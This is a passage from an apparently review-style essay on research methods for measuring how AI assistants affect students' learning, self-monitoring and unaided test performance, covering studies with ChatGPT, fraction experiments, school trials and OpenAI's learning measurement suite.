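In the first experiment, the researchers also asked participants how many problems they would have solved without ChatGPT, which is the question Nora's case calls for. After the task, participants thought they had solved 16.5 problems with ChatGPT and would have solved 11.6 without it. They had actually solved 13.0, so they overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by 3.5 problems. Jansen and colleagues' participants averaged 9.45 without AI, so if the two groups were similar, people overestimated their unaided ability by about two problems. They don't seem to have mistaken ChatGPT's ability for their own, but confirming this would require testing the same people without ChatGPT.

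AI also makes a score less informative about the person who gets it. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, and users' scores clustered around that average. Without AI, the weakest performers tended to overestimate themselves most, which is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Using a model, Fernandes and colleagues found no such effect among ChatGPT users, but they acknowledge that AI may have evened out people's scores without making anyone better at judging their own performance.

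### Judging what one has learned

The LSAT experiments were about performance on a task, but students also need to judge what they will be able to do later. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 learners predicted their scores on a final test with six scored items. On average they scored higher than they predicted, by 0.93 items if they had practised without AI and by 0.53 if they had practised with an ordinary AI assistant. The differences between the study's five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

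Resolution, measured as AUC, was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, again not a significant difference. AUC compares a learner's right answers with their wrong ones, so it can't be calculated for anyone who got every item right or every item wrong. This excluded more than 40% of the learners. A short test can give a usable prediction error for everyone, but measuring resolution takes more questions, with a mixture of right and wrong answers.

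*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of support for students learning about algorithms in a computing course. Generative AI raised students' confidence in their learning more than one of the alternatives did, but led to the worst quiz results of the three. The paper suggests that this could be a failure of metacognition. However, confidence in one's learning isn't a predicted quiz score, so the difference between it and the actual score wouldn't be a calibration bias. A student can rightly feel more confident than she did last week and still know less than her classmates.

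In the first study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence was less closely related to accuracy among participants who chose to request AI advice. In the second study, seeing AI advice did not weaken this relationship. The paper attributes the difference to people's own decisions to rely on the advice. Alternatively, people who judge their own answers poorly may be more likely to request advice. The paper calls its measure "calibration", but it is a correlation between confidence and the completeness of answers, which is closer to resolution. Each participant completed only four trials, too few to estimate this correlation precisely for any one person.

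### The Metacognitive Laziness Scale

Unwillingness to make an effort is a matter of motivation, and researchers usually measure it by asking learners about it. In 2026, Dizon, Mendoza and colleagues published the Metacognitive Laziness Scale, which they built by rewriting six items from an older questionnaire on avoiding schoolwork. They changed an item about choosing easy options "so that I don't have to work too hard" to one about using AI for assignments "so I don't have to think too hard". Another new item is "I don't develop my own study strategies when I can use AI instead". *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the research news service AlphaGalileo, offers the scale to educators as "a practical starting point".

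The sample was 144 students of nursing, pharmacy, medicine and related subjects at a university in Hong Kong, 46% of those invited. They rated each item from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.70. Cronbach's alpha was 0.95, which for six items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.76, so the items nearly repeat one another. A single-factor model had an excellent CFI of 0.998 after three adjustments, but its RMSEA of 0.13 was well above the conventional limit of 0.08.

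Dizon and colleagues compared the scores with students' ratings of a three-week course they had just finished. Students with higher scores reported more boredom and similar feelings (correlation 0.50) and more behaviour such as pretending to work (0.46). The scores were unrelated to how hard students said they worked or how much they said they enjoyed the course.

Pretending to work was also almost unrelated to working hard, although one would expect a negative correlation. Perhaps some students are more willing to agree with unflattering statements about themselves. This shared-method bias would also link the laziness items to those on boredom and pretending.

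The evidence so far suggests that the scale measures motivation more than metacognition. Its items come from a measure of work avoidance, most of its sample items describe avoiding effort, and the researchers did not compare it with any measure of planning, monitoring or calibration. A student who monitors himself very well could still get a high score, for example if he uses AI for every exercise he finds tedious after working out which ones he can skip and still pass.

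To find out what the new scale measures, a researcher could give the same students the scale, the original work-avoidance items and a calibration task. If scores on the new scale correlated at 0.8 with work avoidance and 0.1 with calibration, the scale would be measuring how much students use AI to avoid work. A teacher might still find that useful, but a high score would give her no reason to think that a student had lost track of what they knew.

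Two experiments in which participants reported their own effort got different results. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned participants to write an argument with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT scored lower on a questionnaire about mental effort, attention, deep processing and strategic thinking. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, students with ChatGPT rated their effort and the task's importance at 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.79 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

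This may be because Fan and colleagues' students had already written a full draft by themselves before they got ChatGPT, and they rated the experiment as a whole. In any case, students who report less effort aren't necessarily unwilling to make it, since the tool may have left them with less work to do.

### Brain activity during essay writing

Brain recordings are an alternative to questionnaires and click logs. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) while people wrote essays. Chow reported in *TIME* that the 54 participants were 18 to 39 years old and came from the Boston area. Eighteen wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 without tools.

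Each group kept to one method for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped, so that those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The study lasted four months. The researchers estimated connectivity, the statistical relationship between signals at different electrodes, and reported that it was weakest in the ChatGPT group. They concluded that relying on AI may have cognitive drawbacks.

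In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more cautious interpretation. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The original analysis also involved up to 1,000 statistical tests. Even if the groups didn't differ, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 "significant" results. Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues found the description of the correction too vague to tell how it was done.

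A group with fewer significant brain connections doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall, because a connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group appeared to have more significant connections than the group without tools.

Kosmyna and colleagues' clearest result came from asking participants to quote from their own essays, not from the EEG. Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. That difference is too large to be luck. But people who paste or adapt a chatbot's sentences have less reason to know them by heart, and Stanković and colleagues point out that reciting a sentence is different from understanding an argument. Participants also answered questions about their arguments, which would have been more informative, but Kosmyna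 and colleagues don't report the results.

Even with better statistics, connectivity would not be a measure of learning. Brain activity should differ between composing a sentence and reading one that ChatGPT has written. Stanković and colleagues note that lower connectivity could come from shifts in attention, a change of strategy or weaker motivation. Lower connectivity doesn't show that a person planned less or misjudged her knowledge, and it can't show what she will be able to write next month.

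The fourth session came closest to testing a lasting effect, because former ChatGPT users had to write without help. But participants wrote on topics they had already covered, and nobody returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so the effects of earlier ChatGPT use are hard to separate from those of practice. Jones (2025), in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, quotes another researcher, Makransky, who found the study interesting but said that real students "would and should" use AI differently.

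### Measures that restore monitoring

Asking learners about their thinking could reduce the disengagement it is supposed to detect, because the questions can make them think. If a researcher asks a learner to talk through her plan while she works, she may realise that she doesn't have one and make one. If asked how sure she is of an answer she has just pasted, she may read it for the first time.

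The damage is greatest when the question helps only one group. Suppose students check ten answers, some with AI and some without, and the researcher counts how many of ten errors they catch:

| | Catch without being asked for confidence | Catch when asked for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 7 | 7 |
| Students with AI | 3 | 6 |

Asking for confidence ratings changes nothing for students without AI, who were already monitoring themselves, but it prompts students with AI to make most of the checks they would otherwise skip. A researcher who asked everyone for ratings would find a gap of one error between the groups and conclude that AI hardly matters, when the gap in ordinary homework would be four errors.

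How often this happens is uncertain. In Ngai and Gilbert's reminder experiments, predicting one's score reduced excessive use of reminders only when feedback followed. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how confident they were after every problem and offered money for accurate estimates, but participants still overestimated their scores by nearly four points. Both groups answered the same questions, so the experiment can't show whether the questions made either group more careful.

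Even silent logging can require on-screen tools that encourage planning. Fan and colleagues gave every student an on-screen planner and timer so that planning and monitoring would register as clicks. They also reminded students to focus on the instructions and marking criteria when revising. A student at home with ChatGPT has none of these aids, so the experiment may have made all four groups look more engaged than they would have without them.

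A researcher can reduce the problem by asking for a single estimate after the learner has finished, when it can no longer affect her work. This gives the learner's prediction error but not her resolution, which requires a rating for each answer. To measure both, the researcher could randomly assign half the learners to rate every answer and ask the other half only for a final estimate. If both groups use the AI equally well, rating probably changed the learners' behaviour little. If the group that rated every answer catches more errors, the difference shows how much monitoring the ratings restored.

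## Testing learners after the AI is removed

An unassisted test measures what students can do alone, which chat logs and confidence ratings can't show. Researchers randomly assign learners to practise either with AI or, in the control group, without it, and then give everyone the same test without AI. For courses that aim to build unaided ability, which not all do, this is the most direct way to find out whether AI use has reduced it.

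### The gap and the drop

Suppose a teacher randomly divides her students into three groups to practise algebra. One group has a strong chatbot, another has a weaker chatbot that makes mistakes, and the third works alone. All three then take the same test without AI.

| Group | Score during practice | Score on the test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong chatbot | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Weak chatbot | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
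| No AI | 65% | 70% | None (5 points higher) |

The students with the strong chatbot drop by 20 points more than those with the weak one, but both groups end up at 60%. The strong chatbot did no more harm. It only raised the practice scores further, so there was more to lose when it went. To estimate harm, the teacher has to compare the groups on the test:

harm = control group's test average − AI group's test average

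The answer is 10 points for either chatbot. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues ask for a comparison with how the same students would have done if they had never had the AI, and the control group is a substitute for that. This is reasonable because random assignment should have made the groups about equally able at the start. One student's drop has no such comparison, so we can't tell from it how she would have done after practising alone.

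A pretest without AI helps because a drop in scores between two unaided tests doesn't depend on how good the chatbot was. But scores can also drop because the later questions are harder or the students are tired, so the teacher would still need a control group.

### A filter that AI users could pass

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with a total of 1,222 US adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and 191 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

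| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fractions | Fractions | Reading comprehension |
| People analysed (AI, control) | 185, 120 | 308, 277 | 85, 83 |
| Share excluded (AI, control) | 3%, 26% | 12%, 13% | 18%, 14% |
| Test problems solved (AI, control) | 57%, 74% | 71%, 77% | 76%, 89% |
| Effect size, d | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Test problems skipped (AI, control) | 20%, 11% | 10%, 7% | 8%, 1% |

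The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. In experiment 1, the AI group's solve rate was 17 percentage points lower and the standard deviation was about 38 points, so d was roughly −0.45.

Much of that gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to ensure that everyone left could do basic fractions. But someone who couldn't add fractions could pass this filter by copying GPT-5's answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so they probably removed most of the weakest people from one group and kept them in the other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

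By a rough calculation, about 44 more people would have left the AI group if it had lost the same share as the control group. If those 44 solved only 10% of the test problems, the remaining 141 would have averaged about 72%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 17 points to 2. If the 44 solved 30%, the gap would be about 9 points. The published figures aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

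Only the AI group lost the sidebar from its screen just before the test, so some of its members may have done worse because the change distracted or annoyed them.

### What the repairs changed

Experiment 2 addressed both problems. Everyone first took a pretest of three easy fraction problems without GPT-5, and the researchers excluded people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. The two groups lost similar shares of participants. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the pretest problems and disappeared before the test.

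The gap fell to 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval for d from −0.36 to −0.03. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues changed the filter and the sidebar together, so it's unclear which accounted for more of the original gap. As a further check, they looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems. Among them, the AI group solved 78% of the test problems and the control group 85%, although the paper's counts for this analysis don't quite add up.

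The sidebar was only a partial fix, because losing three worked solutions they had already seen is a much smaller loss for people than losing a tool that answers every question. The new instructions also introduced a difference between the groups. People in the control group were "highly" encouraged to use pen and paper and take their time, while people with AI were told to use it however they liked. Some of the control group's advantage could come from people who followed the pen-and-paper advice and were still working on paper when the test began.

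One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. People in the control group who had solved it a few minutes earlier may have remembered the steps or even the answer, which is a narrower kind of learning than knowing how to multiply fractions.

In experiment 3, 201 people answered reading questions like those in the SAT, a US college admission test. Each person had one pretest question, five practice questions and three test questions. This time the control group's sidebar contained general reading tips. The gap between the groups was 13 points, and it was still 11 points after the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. This is evidence that the result isn't peculiar to fractions, though the groups were small.

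Across the three experiments, skipping accounts for at most about half of the gap in problems solved. In experiment 2, for example, the AI group's skip rate was 3 points higher and its solve rate was 6 points lower. Even if the group had solved all the extra problems it skipped, it would still have been 3 points behind.

### How people used the AI

Liu and colleagues also divided the AI group in experiment 2 by how people said they had used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the test problems, those who got hints or clarifications solved 76%, and those who reported no AI use solved 89%. These differences don't establish that asking for answers lowered scores, because the researchers assigned access at random, not the way people used it. The people who reported no AI use practised without help, much as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher than the control group's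 77%. AI can't have caused that difference if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for answers may have been less so.

The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups started with similar skill and motivation, but the pretest's three easy problems are a weak test of either. Answer-seekers' scores also fell 11 points from the pretest, while the control group's rose by 1, which makes it more plausible that asking for answers did some harm. The researchers say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

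### School mathematics and a new programming library

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested the same idea in a school. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the trial ran in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. KQED, a US public broadcaster, gives the results relative to the students without AI:

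| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

The size of the drop in scores when AI is removed can be a misleading measure of harm. In a study by Bastani and colleagues, students with a hint-giving chatbot had by far the largest advantage during practice, but without it they did as well on the test as students who had never had AI. Students with a plain chatbot gained less during practice and did worse on the test than those who had never had AI. The researchers think that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

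The version that gave hints did not improve test scores either. Students solved more than twice as many practice problems with it, so a school looking only at the practice sessions would have expected a large gain.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied learning at work among 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that handle several jobs at once. Everyone completed two coding tasks with Trio and then took a quiz. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the other half had documentation and web search, so both groups had some help.

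Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, reports that engineers who used AI on the tasks averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). The effect size for quiz scores was 0.74, but this estimate is imprecise because each group had only 26 people (95% interval about 0.2 to 1.3). The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

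News reports give a figure of 17% for both studies, but it is a gap in percentage points in Shen and Tamkin's study and a relative difference in the Turkish trial. Shen and Tamkin's gap is between 50% and the control group's 67%, so it is about a quarter of the control group's score. (The newsletter Engineer's Codex gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or closer to 15 percentage points.) In the Turkish trial, if the control group had averaged 60%, the plain-chatbot group would have averaged about 50%. Contractor and Reyes put the Turkish result at only −0.19 standard deviations.

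Engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. As in experiment 2, people chose how to use the AI, so weaker engineers may have been more likely to have it write the code.

### When AI improves unaided scores

Learners who study with AI don't always do worse when tested without it. In the trial at Middlebury College, Contractor and Reyes had 211 undergraduates learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing, with or without permission to use AI, and then tested them without it. The group allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) above the control group's 56.3%. A week later, it was still 5.1 points ahead.

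The task may explain why this result differs from the one for fractions. Students who copy the answer to a fraction problem miss the practice it was meant to provide, but an explanation can help them learn what carbon capture is. Students with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information, so they seem to have used the chatbot for some of the drafting, which left more time for the facts on the test.

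The essay results suggest that testing only once can be misleading. Overall, the AI group's essays were little better than the control group's while students had AI, but they were better in style and relevance a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. Among students who had mainly used AI to draft text, however, the early gains in essay quality disappeared once the AI was removed.

Two other trials also found benefits. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke paid 334 university students for their exam results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it throughout did better than those who first had to read alone, the opposite of what we would expect if early offloading harmed learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026)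 covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better in supervised, in-person exams.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of AI in schools, reports that students performed better while they had AI, but that results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. Many of the experiments were short, sometimes a single 20-minute session, and many of the participants were adults.

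*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), updated in November, counts 52 papers with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in the earlier edition. Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that those 52 were about 3% of the 1,686 papers in the review. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. Only five of the newly added studies of students took place in US schools.

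Averaging the whole literature wouldn't solve the problem. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 papers that each pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws in them. A pooled figure can also mix scores students got with AI and scores they got without it, and only the unaided scores bear on whether they learned.

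### A tutor that few students used

A University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their course websites in autumn 2025. (Jing Liu is not the Liu who led the fraction experiments.) The courses had 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Their recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes and discussion posts, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

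Students in this study had the tutor during the term, and the outcome was their course grade, not a removal test designed to show what they could do alone. A lower grade could reflect missed assignments as well as weaker knowledge.

A more serious difficulty is that hardly anyone used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the tutor lowered grades only by harming its users, their average loss would have to be:

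0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

A loss that large would move a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom, after perhaps one conversation with a chatbot. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that the tutor could not plausibly have caused it. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* page reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the tutor but never used it.

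Access might still have affected non-users. When an instructor adds an AI tutor, students may assume that AI is welcome and turn to ChatGPT, or the instructor may answer fewer questions herself. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers assigned instructors, not students. If one instructor marks harshly, the grades of all her students fall together, so the 2,379 students provide much less independent evidence than they would if they had been assigned individually. In a conference version of the paper, Jing Liu and colleagues estimated a loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, including those matched only with similar ones. This estimate wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

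The tool did little tutoring in practice. It answered questions directly by default, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer instead. The trial is a good reason not to assume that access to AI will help, but it is weak evidence that using AI reduced anyone's ability.

### What a low score can mean

Even a well-run removal test shows only that the AI group did worse, not why. Suppose Priya practised fractions with a chatbot and then solved one test problem out of three, while similar students who had practised alone averaged two. There are at least four possible explanations:

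- *Less practice:* she never learned the method, because the chatbot did the problems.
- *Lost skill:* she could once do these problems, but has forgotten how after relying on AI.
- *Lower effort:* she could have solved them but didn't think it worth the trouble.
- *Annoyance:* losing the chatbot without warning irritated or distracted her.

Liu and colleagues emphasise effort. They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder afterwards. They treat skipping as a measure of persistence because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But a person might skip a problem because she doesn't know how to start, which is more likely if she has just missed 11 practice problems.

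Lost skill is the least likely explanation for their results, since adults probably don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Skill loss is more plausible when people who already had the skill use AI for months. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies showed signs of losing skill, although that study was observational.

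Additional measures could help to separate the explanations, because each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | If right answers earn money | On a test a week later | With more practice alone | On an unrelated puzzle the same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less practice | Gap remains | Gap probably remains | Learns at a beginner's speed | No gap |
| Lost skill | Gap remains | Gap probably remains | Recovers quickly | No gap |
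| Lower effort | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks if effort recovers | Recovers once she tries | Gap |
| Annoyance | Gap may shrink | Gap disappears | Recovers within a few problems | Gap |

In the fraction experiments, the researchers could easily have paid a random half of each group for every correct test answer. This would have helped separate low effort from missing practice. If the gap between the groups were 6 points without payment and 1 point with it, low effort would explain most of the loss. If payment made no difference, missing practice would be the more likely cause, though a few cents might not be enough to make people try.

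A delayed test is the best check on the effects of annoyance, which should have passed by the following week. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and they acknowledge that the effects they found may not last even a few hours. However, participants may drop out before a delayed test. If struggling students in the AI group are more likely than others to miss the second session, the group will look better than it is. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for both, and 97% came back.

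Relearning speed can distinguish a student who has forgotten a method from one who never learned it. Psychologists express it as savings:

savings = 1 − (problems needed to relearn ÷ problems needed the first time)

Relearning speed can distinguish learners who have forgotten a skill from those who never learned it, even when their test scores are the same. Suppose Rafael and Priya both fail a fractions test in May with the same score. Rafael mastered fractions in October after 20 problems, then relied on a chatbot all winter. Priya let the chatbot do her October problems. If Rafael recovers after five problems, he has needed 75% fewer than the first time (a measure called savings), and most of what he learned was still there. Priya might need all 20. None of the removal trials described here measured relearning speed.

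Transfer tasks show how much the control group gained from its practice. If its advantage in the fraction experiments came mainly from the repeated problem, that advantage should disappear when all the test problems are new. If the group learned a general method, it should also do better at adjusting a recipe to serve a different number of people. Practising fractions shouldn't help anyone with anagrams, so a gap on anagrams would point to effort or annoyance.

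Researchers could also add a group that neither practises nor uses AI. If this group and the AI group both solved 70% of the test problems while the control group solved 77%, AI users would only have missed the benefit of practice. If the AI group instead solved 60%, something must have made its members worse than they were before they started. Experiment 2 had no such group, and its pretest problems were easier than most of the test, so it can't show whether AI users got worse or only missed the benefit of practice.

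### Keeping a group without AI

All of these comparisons require learners who practise without AI, and such learners are increasingly hard to find. When 95% of UK undergraduates use AI in some form, a university can withhold its own chatbot from the control group, but not ChatGPT. *Contamination* means that people in the control group receive what only the other group was supposed to get. It shrinks the gap in a predictable way:

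gap in scores = effect of using AI × difference in the share using it

Suppose practising with AI lowers a student's score by 10 points. If everyone in the AI group uses it and nobody in the control group does, the gap between the groups' average scores is 10 points. If 90% of the AI group and 50% of the control group use it, the gap is only 4 points, and the researchers need about six times as many students to detect it. With fewer, they might miss the gap and wrongly conclude that AI does no harm.

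Cheating on the test can bias the result in either direction. Secret AI use in the control group makes AI practice look more harmful than it is, while secret use in the AI group can hide the harm. At Middlebury, students who had practised with AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to use forbidden resources in the tests, on a base of 5%, even with supervisors in the room. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

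Paying students for right answers makes the problem of cheating worse, because it rewards cheating as well as effort. Liu and colleagues' participants received fixed pay, so they had little to gain from either. The researchers asked them not to use other AI tools or Google, but couldn't watch them at home.

Supervisors can keep learners from using AI during a single session, but not throughout a term. At Middlebury, they kept AI use in the control group close to zero for 35 minutes. *What's Old Is New* (2026) evaluated small-group tutorials in a probability course, where staff could only advise students in the control group not to use AI on their homework. The exams took place in class, so the scores should still reflect what students could do alone, but nobody can be sure whether they had practised with AI.

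Researchers can also accept that everyone has access to AI and randomly encourage some students to use it. Gallegos, in *Guidance Over Adoption*, did this with a study assistant before the midterm exam in an econometrics course at a university in Chile. Researchers can then estimate the effect of AI use by dividing the change in scores by the change in the share of students using AI. If encouragement raises AI use from 50% to 90% and lowers average scores by 4 points, the estimated effect is a drop of 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 points, for students who used AI because they were encouraged to.

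That calculation assumes encouragement affects scores only by changing AI use. If encouragement also affects scores in another way, the result can be as implausible as the loss per user in the Maryland trial.

Banning AI from the control group is now also an intervention in itself. Students who practised mathematics without a chatbot in 2023 were working as they normally did, but a student in 2026 who has written every essay with ChatGPT would have to change her habits to join a control group. She might do badly at first because she isn't used to working without AI. The trial would then underestimate the harm of AI compared with a world in which she had learned to work without it.

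Researchers can avoid banning AI for one group by comparing two kinds of AI, such as a chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints. Students in both groups have help, so they have less reason to look for it elsewhere. The results would help a teacher choose between the two chatbots, but if both groups scored 60%, she still wouldn't know whether they could have reached 70% by studying without AI.

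## Combining measures into one protocol

A test taken without AI can show that a group learned less, but not how its members used the chatbot beforehand. Logs and questionnaires can provide some of that information, but they help only if measures with the same name agree. Psychologists have had a way to check this since 1959.

### Two constructs, two methods

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several constructs by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Two scores for the same construct should correlate even when they come from different methods. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different constructs measured by the same method, because using the same method can make scores for unrelated constructs correlate.

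Suppose a researcher measures offloading and metacognitive disengagement in 300 students, using both a questionnaire and logs. From the logs, she scores offloading as the share of a student's essay that matches the AI's text. She scores disengagement by how rarely the student consulted the marking criteria, reread a source or edited the AI's text before moving on. She gets these invented correlations:

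| | Offloading, questionnaire | Disengagement, questionnaire | Offloading, logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement, questionnaire | 0.65 | | |
| Offloading, logs | 0.30 | 0.12 | |
| Disengagement, logs | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

These scores fail the test because the two offloading scores correlate at 0.30 and the two disengagement scores at 0.25, while the two questionnaire scores correlate at 0.65 and the two log scores at 0.55. A student's answers about offloading therefore predict her answers about disengagement much better than they predict how much AI text is in her essay.

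Offloading and disengagement may really go together, which would raise the correlations within each method. The researcher can estimate how closely they go together from the pairs that differ in both construct and method. If errors in the questionnaire are unrelated to errors in the logs, then:

(true correlation)² = (0.10 × 0.12) ÷ (0.30 × 0.25) = 0.16

The true correlation is then 0.4. The questionnaire scores correlate at 0.65, so at least 0.25 of that must come from the method. The logs have a similar problem, since a student who pastes a whole reply without editing it raises both of her log scores.

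Low agreement between methods can also come from noise or from a mismatch in what the scores cover. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and the log score from a single essay has a reliability of 0.45, their correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.80 × 0.45), or 0.60, even if they measure the same thing. In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), how students responded to an AI assistant's questions varied between assignments and courses as well as between students. A questionnaire about the whole term may therefore disagree with a log of one essay even though both are accurate, so the questionnaire should ask about the logged session.

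Agreement between two measures of offloading wouldn't show that offloading does any harm. The measures could agree closely and still be unrelated to what students can do alone, so a combined protocol also needs a test that students take without AI.

### OpenAI's measurement suite

The most ambitious attempt to combine measures comes from the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) introduced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite in March. OpenAI developed it with the University of Tartu in Estonia and the SCALE Initiative, an education research group at Stanford University. Four of its parts measure something:

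| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in chats and label features such as engagement and error correction |
| Quality graders | Score each moment on whether the learner reached her objective and how well the exchange followed good teaching principles |
| Longitudinal graders | Track changes in a learner's engagement, persistence and metacognitive strategies over time |
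| Third-party tests | Measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access to ChatGPT |

A fifth part consists of instructions that change how the chatbot teaches. Schools can also add exam scores, classroom observations and attendance.

The classifiers and both kinds of grader work from the same chats, so by Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, agreement among them is weak evidence that any of them is right. If a student types "let me check I've understood" out of politeness, all three could count it as monitoring. The exam scores and third-party tests are more valuable because they come from outside the conversation. But ChatGPT also delivers the third-party tests, so someone has to make sure learners take them without its help.

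A chat can also follow good teaching principles without producing much learning. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admission test, scored 2,139 AI sessions and 135 human ones on six teaching rules. One rule concerned whether the tutor asked the student early on to try a problem. Another concerned whether the tutor answered a student's reply with a message of at least 140 words that included a solution or calculation. Such a message might do the student's work for her or give her the explanation she was missing. *StudentBench* did not check whether following the six rules predicted learning, and OpenAI's quality graders need the same check.

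Following learners over time has better support. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) coded students' chats and found that changes in how they sought help predicted their unaided performance. It concluded that isolated prompts are not enough to characterise how a student uses AI. It also describes its chat measures as imperfect approximations of how students regulate their learning. The conversations were short, so the researchers had few observations for estimating how each student changed.

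### The trial behind the suite

OpenAI says the suite grew out of a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students with hints and checks their understanding. The researchers randomly assigned more than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams to three groups. The control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated overviews switched off. The other two groups used one version of study mode for the first subject and switched to the other version for the second. The study sessions before each exam nominally lasted 40 minutes.

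In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher, in relative terms, than the control group. In neuroscience, they scored slightly higher than the control group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Technical problems also reduced some students' time with study mode.

The analysis included everyone who was offered study mode, however little they used it. This keeps the groups comparable, because dropping the students who barely used it would have left only the keener ones in that group. But one clear result from two exams is modest evidence. Because the control group had no AI, the trial can't show whether study mode prevents harm that ordinary ChatGPT would have done. An exam soon after a study session also can't show whether the gain lasts, which OpenAI says is what really matters.

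### Waiting for Estonia

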